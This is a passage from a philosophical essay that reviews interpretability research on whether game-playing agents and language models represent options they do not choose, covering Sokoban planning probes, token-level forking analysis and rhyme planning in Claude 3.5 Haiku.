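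Ownership might seem easier to establish. The network's input labels pieces as the player's or the opponent's rather than as white or black, and the board is turned so that the player's side is always at the same end. Its features follow this distinction. In BT4, one feature marks squares where the opponent's queen threatens checkmate, and another marks squares where the player's own queen or rook could give it. When the network plays without search, it chooses moves only for the side it is playing. A defender could say that it therefore needs no further marker of whose options they are, just as Perry's people need no marker of place when they talk about their local weather.

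During a search, however, the same network also evaluates positions in which the opponent is to move. The input then shows the board from the opponent's side, with the opponent's pieces labelled as "the player's". The label therefore refers to whoever is to move, and the network processes the opponent's options the same way as its own. Only the search tree distinguishes the two, by switching the sign of the evaluation at each turn.

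## A Sokoban agent that forms and drops plans

Leela's network can look ahead along two lines of play, but it seems to process them separately. In a smaller network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, researchers have found plans that compete directly with each other and plans that the network drops for better ones.

### The puzzle and the agent

A Sokoban player moves around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares by walking into the boxes. The player cannot pull a box, so a single careless push can make a level unsolvable. The levels used in this research have four boxes, four targets and an eight-by-eight playing area. The agent loses 0.1 of reward for each move and 1 for pushing a box off a target. It earns 1 for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the level.

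*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the DRC agent, whose internals later researchers studied. DRC stands for "deep repeated ConvLSTM", a recurrent network that carries activations from one move to the next. The usual version has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. Like Leela's network, it has separate activations for each square of the board. It outputs action probabilities and one estimate of its prospects, but no separate value for each action. Guez and colleagues trained it with a relative of REINFORCE that uses this estimate as the baseline, and gave it no model of the game and no search program.

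The agent solved 99% of the test levels at the easiest of three difficulty settings. Guez and colleagues chose to judge planning by behaviour, and found that the agent could handle new layouts, learn from little data and make use of extra thinking time, which researchers provide by making it stand still while the network keeps running. Guez and colleagues doubted that a definition of planning should exclude a network that had learned to imitate a planning program almost perfectly. This is close to the lenient position, and Block's conversation machine is a problem for both views.

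### Reading a plan from the activations

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a DRC agent for information about the direction from which it would next enter each square and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. The possible labels for each were up, down, left, right and never. The researchers let the agent play 3,000 levels and labelled every square according to what the agent went on to do there. They then trained probes to predict each square's labels from only the 32 activations for that square in one layer.

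On new levels, these probes did far better than similar probes given the board itself, so the network had already worked out a good deal about where it would go. When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

The researchers also made the agent stand still for the first five moves of 1,000 levels, which gave the network 15 extra internal steps. Over those steps, the probes became better at predicting what the agent would eventually do. A DRC agent sometimes gains time on its own by walking in circles. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) noticed that their agent often circled near the start of a level without touching a box, even though every move reduced its reward. When they made it stand still for six moves first, about three-quarters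 of the early circles disappeared. The plan detected by their probe also grew faster during circles, by about 2.0 squares per move compared with 1.4 at similar points in other levels.

### Steering the agent onto a longer route

To test whether the plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues built 25 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 25 in which it could push one box to a target by a short or a long route. They rotated and reflected these to make 200 levels of each type. Normally the agent takes the short route. The researchers used the directions their probes had learned to change the agent's activations, adding the signal for "never" to squares along the short route and a single directional signal at the start of the long one. The intervention counted as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated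 the procedure with random signals of about the same size.

| Intervention | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer walking route, trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Longer walking route, random signals | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Longer box route, trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Longer box route, random signals | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Each figure is an average over five sets of signals. The random results for walking routes varied widely, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points, so some random signals must have worked much more often than others. The trained signals were still clearly better on average, but the gap was only about 25 points for box routes in the first layer.

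Taufeeque and colleagues thought these hand-built levels too simple, since most required little long-term planning. They tried to change individual moves in about 24,000 situations from hard levels. Changing the signal for a box's direction had the intended effect in 49.3% of cases, while changing the signal for the agent's direction worked in only 7.1%. Bush and colleagues had found it easier to steer the agent's walk than a box. The difference may arise because the agent mainly follows its plan for the boxes, and its walking plan matters only when it is not pushing one.

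In the hard levels, the intervention seemed to work only when the new push would not leave a box obviously stuck. When Taufeeque and colleagues counted a success if any of the three alternative directions worked without trapping the box, the success rate for boxes rose to 82.5%. Perhaps something else in the network registers where the push would lead and prevents it, which would be information about the outcome of an unchosen action. The researchers also offer a more mundane explanation. They changed the activations at only one square, so the surrounding squares still carried the old plan, and the contradiction may have made the network malfunction.

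### Predicting an act and representing an alternative

These experiments give good evidence that the agent has states about its future moves and acts on them. But the probe's labels came from what the agent went on to do, so the correct label for a route it did not take is normally "never". A perfect probe would therefore show nothing along that route, even if the network represented it in detail.

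An agent can predict what it will do without representing any alternative. A commuter who has caught the same train for twenty years can predict that she will catch it tomorrow, though she may never have thought of taking the bus.

The "never" signal concerns particular squares the agent will not enter, but this is not enough to represent the unchosen route. The same signal applies to squares inside walls, so it does not distinguish a route the agent could have taken from one it could not. It also carries no information about what would happen along the route.

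The interventions do not fill this gap. If someone swaps a delivery driver's route sheet and she takes the long way round, we learn that she follows the sheet, but not whether she had considered the long way beforehand. Bush and colleagues likewise put a signal for the long route into the network, but they supplied only the first step, and in their examples the network worked out the rest. It can therefore plan the long route once something rules out the short one. The success rates do not show whether it had planned that route before the intervention.

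### Plans that the agent replaces

Better evidence about unchosen options comes from cases where the probes predict a push that the agent never makes. In one example from Bush and colleagues, the probe first shows a short route for a box through a corridor. The agent could push the box into the corridor, but this would block its way to another box and target and make the level unsolvable. Over the next few internal steps, the network replaces this route with a longer one. In another example, the probe first shows two boxes heading for the same target, although one of them cannot reach any other target. By the fifth internal step, the other box has a route to a different target.

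The agent had the option of pushing the box into the corridor and did not take it. Some of the other dropped plans were not options. One required the agent to push a box down when it could not get above the box. If the network represented that push as possible, it made the same mistake as Fred the smoker.

It is hard to know how much weight to give these cases. Bush and colleagues present five examples of infeasible routes and five of conflicts over targets, all from levels designed to make plans easy to see, and do not measure how often such changes happen. The early arrows might be plans the network later rejects, but they might also be probe errors or by-products of an unfinished computation. The improvement in accuracy over 15 internal steps doesn't show which explanation is right, because the F1 score used to measure it penalizes missing arrows as well as wrong ones, so it would rise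 even if the early plans were merely incomplete.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence that the network drops plans because they fail. The researchers studied the network trained for the 2024 paper, but read its activations directly instead of using probes. Each of the three layers has 32 channels, each a grid with one number per square. They found that 59 of the 96 channels track the paths of boxes or of the agent. A "box-right" channel, for example, is active on squares from which the agent will push a box to the right. When they erased what these 59 channels had carried over from the previous move, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37.

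The network builds a path by extending activity from square to square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The weights that do this encode how each move changes a position, so the network has in effect learned part of a model of the game without being given one. Obstacles produce negative activity, which the same weights spread back along any path that runs into an obstacle. In one level, a path reached a wall, the negative activity weakened it back to an earlier junction, and the network switched to a different route from that junction. When the researchers forced the activity at the wall to be positive, the network kept the bad path and planned to push the box through the wall.

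They then repeated this intervention in 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a square with negative activity. Making that activity positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for the channels for distant moves and 48.9% for the channels for moves about to happen. They note that negative activity in the second group also has other functions, such as suppressing rival plans.

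These results bear on the availability requirement. The negative activity marks a path as blocked and helps remove it from the plan. The mark can also be wrong, as when the experimenters changed it and the network planned a route through a wall. It is less clear whether the network marks the remaining paths as open. Positive activity along a path might mean that a box can go that way, or only that the agent is going to push it that way.

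### Two routes at once

The network might hold only one plan for a box at a time, even if it drops some plans because they fail. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no evidence that the network holds several plans at once or has a mechanism for comparing their values. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent has plans but does not search.

The 2025 paper does find that the agent can hold competing plans at once. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level in which a box could reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. At first, both routes were active with similar strength. But channels for different directions inhibit one another on the same square, and within the first two moves the slightly stronger route suppressed the other. When the researchers cut the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active. They report the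 same kind of inhibition in four other separately trained networks.

The change of method probably explains why the two papers disagree. The 2024 probe assigned each square a single direction, so it could not show that the network had plans to push the same box both down and right. Separate channels for each direction can be active at the same time, so they can reveal both plans.

This is the best evidence from Sokoban that the network meets the content requirement for an unchosen option. A box cannot leave a square in two directions at once, so if both states are predictions, at least one is false. On Millikan's theory, it is more natural to treat them as directive states, each with the function of getting the box pushed in one of the two directions. On either reading, the network has a state about a push it does not make. Unlike the values in a deep Q-network, the two states also compete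 inside the network.

Taufeeque and colleagues liken the strength of the network's activity for a path to an action value, but note that it doesn't fall with the path's length, even though every move reduces the reward. To test this, they started the network with two partly built paths for the same box, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer path because that path's activity was stronger when it reached the target. When the longer path had three squares left to build and the shorter one had two, the network chose the shorter one. It usually chooses short paths because it finishes building them sooner.

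The network therefore seems to have information about whether a route reaches a target or hits a wall, but not about how long the route is. This is arguably enough for the outcome requirement, since someone who knows only that two roads both lead to town still has some idea of where each would take her. The use requirement is harder to judge. The network responds sensibly to what its state represents when it drops a path that runs into a wall, but not when it prefers a 13-square path to a 7-square one because the longer path's signal is stronger.

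The losing route also does not last long in the network. If blame requires an agent to believe in an alternative when it acts, one that the network suppressed several moves earlier may not be enough. A driver who chose between two roads at breakfast still knows at the junction that she could take the other. Taufeeque and colleagues do not report a comparable memory of the rejected route. The channels for distant moves do escape the inhibition, but they preserve a later part of the plan, such as a second push from a square that another box will cross first.

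The evidence is mixed on whether the network represents its plans as its own. Bush and colleagues gave it levels with no agent on the board, and it still formed paths from boxes to targets, though in some cases they later disappeared. A plan can therefore form without an agent to carry it out, which suggests that its content is closer to "the box could go this way" than to "I could push the box this way". But the network also drops routes that would require the agent to stand somewhere it cannot reach. In those levels, the plan seems to depend on what this particular agent can reach, even if nothing in the network marks the agent as itself.

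## Token probabilities and the answers a language model could have given

Each output of the Sokoban agent is a complete move, such as a step to the left. A language model outputs one token at a time, but the acts people ask about, such as refusing a request, usually take many tokens. Its token probabilities are therefore only indirectly related to the probabilities of these acts.

### Many wordings, one act

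Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write a fake job reference, and it replies "I can't help with that", "Sorry, no" or "I'd rather not" with a probability of 0.2 each, and "Sure, here it is" with a probability of 0.4. (The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.) The chatbot refuses 60% of the time, even though its most probable single reply is "Sure, here it is".

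*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes how the wording of answers misled people who tested early language models on multiple-choice questions. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". When the researchers replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.", "Canada" had the higher probability, because people seldom write "U.S. of A.". To correct for this, they divided each answer's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral phrase such as "the answer is:". This raised the largest GPT-3 model's score on one set of school science questions from 33.2% to 58.0%, but lowered the score on another test from 57.6% to 53.5%.

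*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that competition from unlisted wordings cannot change which listed answer wins if their total probability is smaller than the gap between the top two listed answers. If the listed answers have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.25, the first still wins even if the remaining 0.20 all belongs to the second.

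A more general solution is to compute probabilities over meanings. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) samples several replies, groups those that imply one another, adds up the probabilities in each group and takes the entropy of the totals. For the fake reference, the entropy is 1.33 over the four wordings but 0.67 over the two acts. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) adds a group for replies that express none of the answers under study.

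The researcher decides which answers count as the same act. A curt refusal and a refusal that offers to help with an honest reference might be one option or two, and the token probabilities do not determine which.

A single token also rarely completes an act. A reply that starts with "Sure" may turn out to be "Sure, I see why you'd want that, but no". Researchers who study models that reason in writing, including Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, therefore distinguish the word a model is about to write from the answer it will eventually give. Even a model asked for a one-letter answer may start with something else. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, asked Google's Gemma-4-31B to choose between two routes by replying only "A" or "B". In 471 of 4,800 cases, the most probable first token was neither letter. In the 75 of these that didn't involve deliberately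 misleading rewards, it was always "To". Sion obtained a choice by comparing only the logits of "A" and "B", but in those 471 cases the model would most likely have written something else.

### Whose choice the draw is

The sampler, the code outside the network that picks each token, has settings that can change what the model is likely to do. One setting, temperature, divides every logit by a fixed number before the softmax. With a temperature of 0.5, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 instead of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Nucleus sampling, another common method, keeps only the most probable tokens, adding them in order until their total probability reaches a threshold such as 0.9. As *Neural Bayesian Sequential Routing* (2026) explains, it then rescales the probabilities of the tokens that remain. With the original probabilities and a threshold of 0.9, it would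 remove the third token and give the other two 0.73 and 0.27.

For a given text, the network computes the same activations whatever the sampler's settings. If nucleus sampling has removed the third token, the sampler cannot select it, but the network's activations at that step are the same as if it could. A state that marked the token as available would be wrong, just as the robot's state would be wrong if it marked a bricked-up passage as open.

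It is therefore unclear what chooses the sampled token. If the agent is the network alone, it produces a distribution and never chooses a token. Its alternatives are other distributions, like the mixed strategies in rock-paper-scissors. If the agent includes the sampler, it does choose tokens, but it does so using a random number unrelated to the tokens' consequences. Random selection need not rule out choice. Someone who tosses a coin to decide between two restaurants has still chosen where to eat, at least if she first narrowed the options to those two and would accept either.

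In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) imagine someone who starts a story with "Billy woke up in a" and then says "hole" when she meant "hotel". She is unlikely to change the story to fit the slip, but a language model might. They suggest that people usually have some plan before they speak, whereas language models may decide what to say as each token comes up. The speaker's case differs from the model's if the model has nothing in mind before a token is drawn.

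### Forking Paths Analysis

Bigelow and colleagues developed a way to measure how much depends on each token. Forking Paths Analysis starts by having a model write one complete answer, the base path. At each position in it, the researchers look up the other tokens the model could have written there. For each one with a probability of at least 5%, they put it in place of the original token and let the model write on to the end 30 times. A second model then extracts the final answer from every continuation. The result at position t is an outcome distribution:

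o_t(A) = Σ_w p(w | text before t) · P(A | text before t, then w)

Here A is a final answer, w runs over the possible tokens at position t, and the 30 continuations give an estimate of the last factor.

Suppose a coat costs £80 after a 20% discount, and a model has to work out the original price. The right answer is £100, but a model that adds 20% to £80 will get £96. At the start of its working, the model might write one of three words:

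| Next token | Probability | Continuations ending in £100 | Continuations ending in £96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Divide" | 0.6 | 90% | 10% |
| "Add" | 0.3 | 5% | 95% |
| "Let" | 0.1 | 50% | 50% |

The outcome distribution gives £100 a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.61, and £96 about 0.39. If the sampler draws "Add", the probability of £100 drops to 0.05 at the next position. Bigelow and colleagues call a token like this a forking token.

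They found many such tokens in GPT-3.5. In one question, the model had to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most probable outcome until the 34th token, where the model wrote "Mia". From then on, nearly every continuation ended with Mia Sara, who was born on the same day in 1967. In a physics problem, the fork came at the first digit of the answer, where "9" had a probability of 54% and "8" had 29%. Some forks were less obvious, as in an arithmetic problem where the likely answer depended on whether the model opened a bracket to add an unnecessary detail.

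The analysis used 30 questions from each of seven tasks and about a million tokens for each base path. A statistical test detected at least one abrupt change in 63% of the answers to a letter puzzle and 43% of those to general-knowledge questions, but in none of the answers about coin flips.

Some of the smaller fluctuations were probably noise. With 30 continuations, the estimate for an answer whose true probability is 50% is typically off by about nine percentage points. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, analysed 100 questions with two eight-billion-parameter models, using 200 continuations per alternative and 1.77 billion tokens in total. With that many samples, the outcome distribution was flat or drifted slowly over most of a text and changed sharply at a few forks. Most tokens seem to make little difference to the answer. The study covered only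 multiple-choice questions and fairly short texts.

Neither study looks inside the model. An outcome distribution concerns whole answers instead of single tokens, but it still describes a disposition to produce some outcomes more than others, as the odds for each face of a loaded die do.

At a fork, a word that leads to the right answer can rank just below the model's first choice. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives three examples from arithmetic problems answered by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. In each problem, the model's first choice at the fork was a common word or punctuation mark that led it to leave out part of the question, such as the host of a birthday party. When the researchers weakened a direction in the activations that favours common tokens, a word that the model had already ranked second or third became its first choice, and the model went on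 to the right answer. This shows that the model had scored the better word, but not that it had any information about the answer that word would lead to.

### Steering before and after a fork

Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, looked for that information in the activations of the same Llama model. In their main example, a bookseller makes a 10% profit by selling a book for 27.50, and the model has to work out the profit or loss at 25.75. The book cost 25, so the right answer is a 3% profit. The model worked out the cost correctly but then wrote "Now, we can calculate the loss" and answered with a 3% loss. A 3% profit was still a likely answer until the model wrote the word "loss", at token 114.

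To steer the model towards an answer, the researchers collected 500 of its texts that ended with that answer and 500 that ended with another. They averaged the activations in each group and subtracted one average from the other. They then added this difference to the model's activations from some point in the base path onward and sampled ten continuations. They measured success as the share of continuations that reached the desired answer, minus the share that would have reached it without steering.

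Steering towards "3% profit" worked fairly well until token 114 and hardly at all afterwards. Across the positions in this text, steering success correlated at 0.57 with the original probability of the answer, both on logarithmic scales. The average correlation over four texts was 0.64. Zur and colleagues conclude that steering works best while the model has other paths available and has not committed to an answer.

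The evidence is thin, because four texts contain only a few forks, even if they contain many tokens, and the researchers picked questions on which the model was unsure. We would also expect this pattern if the model had no state about the other answer. Suppose the vector always adds 1 to the log odds of "3% profit". It would raise a probability of 50% to 73%, but a probability of 1% to less than 3%. The same addition changes the probability less when the answer is already improbable, whatever the reason.

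The vector came mostly from late in the texts, around token 200 in the bookseller example, where the answer had probably already appeared, so it may encode something like "this text says 3% profit". The researchers supplied the alternative, as with the signals that sent the Sokoban agent on a longer route, so the model's response does not show that the model had represented it beforehand.

### Reading later answers from the activations

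In their second experiment, Zur and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the outcome distribution at each token from the model's unmodified activations there, using ten algebra problems. They measured the probe's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction. If the true distribution over two answers is 60:40, a prediction of 37:63 has an error of about 0.11, and one of 30:70 about 0.19.

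A probe trained on activations from Llama's eighth layer predicted Llama's answers with an average error of 0.11. Always predicting the most common answer gave an error of 0.85, and treating all answers as equally likely gave 1.53. The researchers then gave the same text to Gemma-2 2B and trained a probe on its activations to predict Llama's answers. That probe's error was 0.19. The researchers take the difference between the two probes as a sign that Llama's activations carry information about its future answers beyond what is in the text, and they conclude in their abstract that models "implicitly represent the space of possible paths".

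The labels in this experiment include answers that the model did not give in the base path. This is an advantage over the Sokoban probes, whose labels recorded only what the agent went on to do. If the distribution over two answers is 60:40, the probe has to recover the 40% as well as the 60%.

But Gemma's activations are almost as useful as Llama's. Compared with always predicting the most common answer, Llama's activations reduce the error by 0.74 and Gemma's by 0.66, about nine-tenths as much. Most of what the probe needs is therefore available to any competent reader of the text. For example, a reader who has just seen that the next step is to calculate the loss can predict that the solution will end with a loss.

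The remaining difference of 0.08 could have several causes. One is that Gemma, the smaller model, may follow algebra less well, so a stronger reader might close the gap. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) illustrates how much the choice of reader matters. In that study, a probe on a model's activations and a simple classifier of the text each predicted whether the model's eventual answer would be correct, using only the start of texts that had not yet stated an answer. The probe scored 0.758 and the classifier 0.641, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across different questions, though, predictions from the activations were not better than those of every reader of the text.

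Zur and colleagues' test was also easy in one respect, because the token positions they held out came from the same ten problems as the training positions. *Forking Fast* found that outcome distributions barely change over long stretches of text, so a probe could predict the distribution well by identifying which stretch a token belonged to, without detecting any general sign of uncertainty. That larger study repeated the resampling but not the steering or the probing.

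Llama's advantage might also come from its next-token probabilities. In the discount example, anyone who knows that the next word has probability 0.6 of being "Divide" and 0.3 of being "Add" can make a good guess at the outcome distribution. Llama's activations determine these probabilities, whereas Gemma's activations determine its own. A probe on Llama's activations could use this information even if Llama did not represent where either word would lead.

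### The next word or the final answer

Han and colleagues tested whether a probe detected the next word or the final answer. They used puzzles with several candidate answers, which a model discussed in writing before choosing one. They selected texts in which the model named a wrong candidate before the right one but ultimately chose the right one. At the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, they trained one probe to identify the candidate it was about to name and another to identify its final answer.

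In Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time. The second was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. Results were similar in Llama-3.1-8B, at 86.7% and 24.0%. The final answer became readable only when the model was about to write it. A probe identified the answer 18.2% of the time sixteen tokens before it first appeared in the conclusion, and 85.7% of the time one token before. The second probe could detect a final-answer signal that the researchers had planted.

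Before these models write a candidate they will reject, they do have a state about it, but that state concerns the word they are about to write. Similarly, a person reading a menu aloud has the word "fish" in mind before she says it, whether or not she is thinking of ordering the fish.

The result does not hold everywhere. When Han and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on general-knowledge questions, with a probe that pooled information from the whole text so far, the final answer was much easier to read than the next candidate. The model, the task and the probe had all changed, so Han and colleagues cannot say which change made the difference.

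The difficulty of the question is probably part of the explanation. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained similar pooling probes on two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On easy questions that mainly required recall, the probes could identify the final answer almost from the start, long before another model could detect an answer in the text. On hard science questions, the probes began near chance and improved as the reasoning went on. Probes that read a single token at a time stayed near chance on new questions, which is another reason for caution about Zur and colleagues' single-token probe.

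*Why2Speak* (2026) studied a model that reasons in writing before it acts or abstains. Three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, the model's activations predicted its decision no better than the text did, with a score of at most 0.68 on the scale from 0.5 to 1. At the end, the score was 0.976, but by then the activations may only reflect what the model has just written.

### A forecast is not yet an option

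Even a perfect probe for the outcome distribution would not show that the model represents its possible answers as options. A woman who knows that she loses her temper in four out of ten meetings with her brother represents something she may not do, but she need not regard it as something she could choose. Similarly, a state that predicts a 40% chance of answering "3% profit" could be a forecast about a text that doesn't represent any answer as open to the model.

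Gemma's success makes this reading more plausible. Gemma is not answering the question, so any information in its activations about the possible endings is about someone else's text. If Llama's activations contain the same kind of information, the fact that Llama is producing the text is not enough to meet the ownership requirement. The probe does not test the use requirement either, because nobody changed the state it reads to see whether the answer changed accordingly. The steering experiment did change the answer, but it used a vector built in a different way.

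A different kind of experiment suggests that activations can contain an answer the model never gives. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin et al., 2026) reports that copying activations from a written chain of reasoning into another run of the model sometimes recovered the correct answer, even though the original chain had ended with a wrong one. This is closer to a state about an unchosen answer, but the second run may perform some of the computation that turns those activations into an answer. A model could also have the information needed for a correct answer without having considered that answer.

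Sion tried to read an unchosen course of action directly. In the experiment with routes A and B, a probe had to identify the second stop on the route that Gemma did not choose, from six candidates, in both of two related versions of the puzzle. It succeeded in 2.0% of 293 pairs, while a program that used only simple features of the text and the model's choice succeeded in 19.5%. But the probe could not reliably recover even some labels printed in the prompt, so its failure is weak evidence about what Gemma represents. A later version used a better instrument that passed its sensitivity checks. Its probe was right 52.1% of the time where chance was 50%, a difference too small to distinguish from luck.

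## Unused continuations inside a language model: path-finding and rhyme

Sion looked for an unchosen route in a large general-purpose model and did no better than chance. Such a route is easier to look for in a small model trained only to find routes. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained several such models and measured how much their activations reveal about a correct route that the model does not go on to write.

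### A puzzle with two right answers

The models are transformers with the architecture of a small GPT-3. Each puzzle lists connections between numbered points, and the model has to write a route from point 1 to point 2. For example, the list "17 1, 8 2, 11 8, 13 2, 1 11, 17 13" allows two answers, 1–11–8–2 and 1–17–13–2. Every puzzle has exactly two correct routes, which share only their start and end points. It also has some short side branches and at least one decoy, a route of the same length that starts at point 1 but doesn't end at point 2. Correct routes have two points between the start and the goal in short puzzles and four in long ones. The researchers number the points at random in each puzzle, so the model can't learn that 17, say, usually leads to the goal.

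Both routes are correct solutions, so when the model writes 1–11–8–2, it could instead have given the route through 17 and 13.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did not use a probe to look for the unused route. They calculated mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(A;B) = Σ p(a,b) · log₂ [ p(a,b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ]

The sum runs over every pair of values that A and B can take. Suppose a maze's exit is equally often on the left and on the right, and a summary of the robot's activations is either X or Y. If X always goes with left and Y with right, the mutual information is 1 bit, which is enough to tell which side the exit is on. If this pairing holds nine times in ten, the mutual information is 0.53 bits, and if it holds half the time, it is zero.

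To calculate this, a researcher has to count how often each pair of values occurs. This is impractical with raw activations, because the model computes about 590,000 numbers while reading the prompt for a short puzzle, and the same combination will almost never occur twice. The researchers therefore trained one network to compress these numbers into one of 256 codes, and another to try to rebuild the numbers from the code. Training favours codes that make the rebuilt numbers more accurate, and it uses no information about routes. Another pair of networks compresses each short route into one of 512 codes. The researchers could then count how often each activation code occurred with each route code.

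Some of the models learned to predict only the next token, and others learned to predict the next two. For the puzzles that a model had solved, the researchers divided the mutual information between its activations and the unused route by the mutual information between its activations and a decoy.

| Puzzles | Training | Puzzles solved | Information about the unused route, relative to the decoy |
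|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Next token | 92% | 7.60 times |
| Short | Next two tokens | 88% | 6.29 times |
| Long | Next token | 60% | 1.45 times |
| Long | Next two tokens | 85% | 1.82 times |

### What the ratio can establish

The prompt lists every connection on both correct routes and on the decoy, so activations that merely stored the list should carry some information about the unused correct route and about as much about the decoy. The written route does not help tell these two apart, because both avoid its points. A ratio well above 1 therefore suggests that the network treats routes that reach the goal differently from one that does not.

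The model could do this without tracing both routes. The researchers never attach side branches to the goal, so point 2 appears in only two connections, "8 2" and "13 2" in the example. A model that identified only the points connected to 2 would find one of the two intermediate points on each correct route and none on the decoy. In a long puzzle, the same shortcut would find only one intermediate point in four, which may partly explain why the ratio is lower there.

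Another result fits this explanation. In short puzzles, the activations carry more information about the second intermediate point on the written route than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal. If so, it could start by finding both neighbours of the goal and then trace only one of them back to the start.

The drop from short to long puzzles is also hard to interpret because the method changed along with the route length. For long puzzles, the researchers calculated the mutual information for each point separately and took the average, instead of compressing whole routes into codes.

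The accuracies partly indicate how much information each model had about the correct routes before it started writing. In a long puzzle, three main routes leave the start, and two of them are correct. A model that picked one at random and followed it without a mistake would solve 67% of the puzzles. The model that solved 60% may therefore have had little information about which routes reached the goal, so its ratio of 1.45 is weak evidence. A short puzzle has two correct routes and two decoys, so the same strategy would solve half of the puzzles, and the models that solved 92% and 88% must have had more information.

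A ratio also does not show how much information is present. It is 7.6 whether the activations carry 3.8 bits about the unused route and 0.5 about the decoy, or 0.038 and 0.005. Identifying two intermediate points, in order, from the 26 available takes about 9.3 bits, but a code chosen from 256 can carry at most 8. The code therefore cannot fully identify the unused route, although the activations might. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues say they do not treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning, and they draw conclusions only from comparisons within one setting.

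This is modest evidence for the content requirement, since the activations contain information about at least part of a particular route that the model does not write. If that information includes the fact that the route reaches the goal, it is also relevant to the outcome requirement. The use requirement is untested because the researchers did not change the activations and check whether the model chose a different route.

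The ratio doesn't help with availability, because it only separates good answers from bad ones, and the model is just as able to write the decoy as a correct route. Sometimes it does write a wrong answer. The ratio doesn't bear on ownership either. The activations may describe only the graph and nothing about what the model could write, just as a road map shows two ways into a town without representing either as a way for the map to go.

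### Candidate rhymes before the line begins

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic did intervene on an alternative that they had found inside a model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes their study of how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. They expected the model to start the second line and look for a rhyme on reaching its end, rather than choose the rhyme beforehand and write towards it.

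The researchers used a transcoder, a network that imitates part of the model's computation with features that are easier to interpret. It had 30 million features, only a few of which are active at any moment. They labelled features by looking at the texts that activate them, traced how the features influence one another, and tested the resulting explanation by changing activations in the original model.

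Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model's most probable continuation was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated them.

The "rabbit" features also affected the middle of the line by promoting features that are active before phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different middle that suited the other candidate, "habit". Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, quote the new line as "His hunger was a powerful habit".

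In another experiment, the researchers suppressed both candidates and activated a feature for "green" that they had found in a different poem. This made "green" a likely last word when they did it at the line break, but had no effect at any other token.

They also activated "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly selected poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for instance, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" in one run and a line about a lone white rabbit in another. These words came from researchers, as did the signals for the Sokoban agent's longer route. "Habit" is more interesting because it was active before anyone intervened.

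Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have lacked features for some of the words, or the model may not always plan. The researchers also call their published cases a biased sample, because their methods gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### The same question in other models

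Claude 3.5 Haiku is proprietary, so outside researchers have looked for similar planning in models whose weights are public. Maar and colleagues tested 23 of them, ranging from one to 32 billion parameters. Like Zur and colleagues, they steered each model with the difference between two average activations, here taken at the ends of lines with two different rhyme sounds. Adding this difference at a single token of a new poem shifted the rhyme in every model and also changed the words leading up to it. For example, "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They call such planning a "universal mechanism".

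However, the last word of the first line, which the second line has to rhyme with, was the only token where this worked in every model. Changing the activations there is much like changing the word. A model that attended to that word only when it needed a rhyme would respond in the same way, without having represented any rhyme in advance. Changing the activations at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

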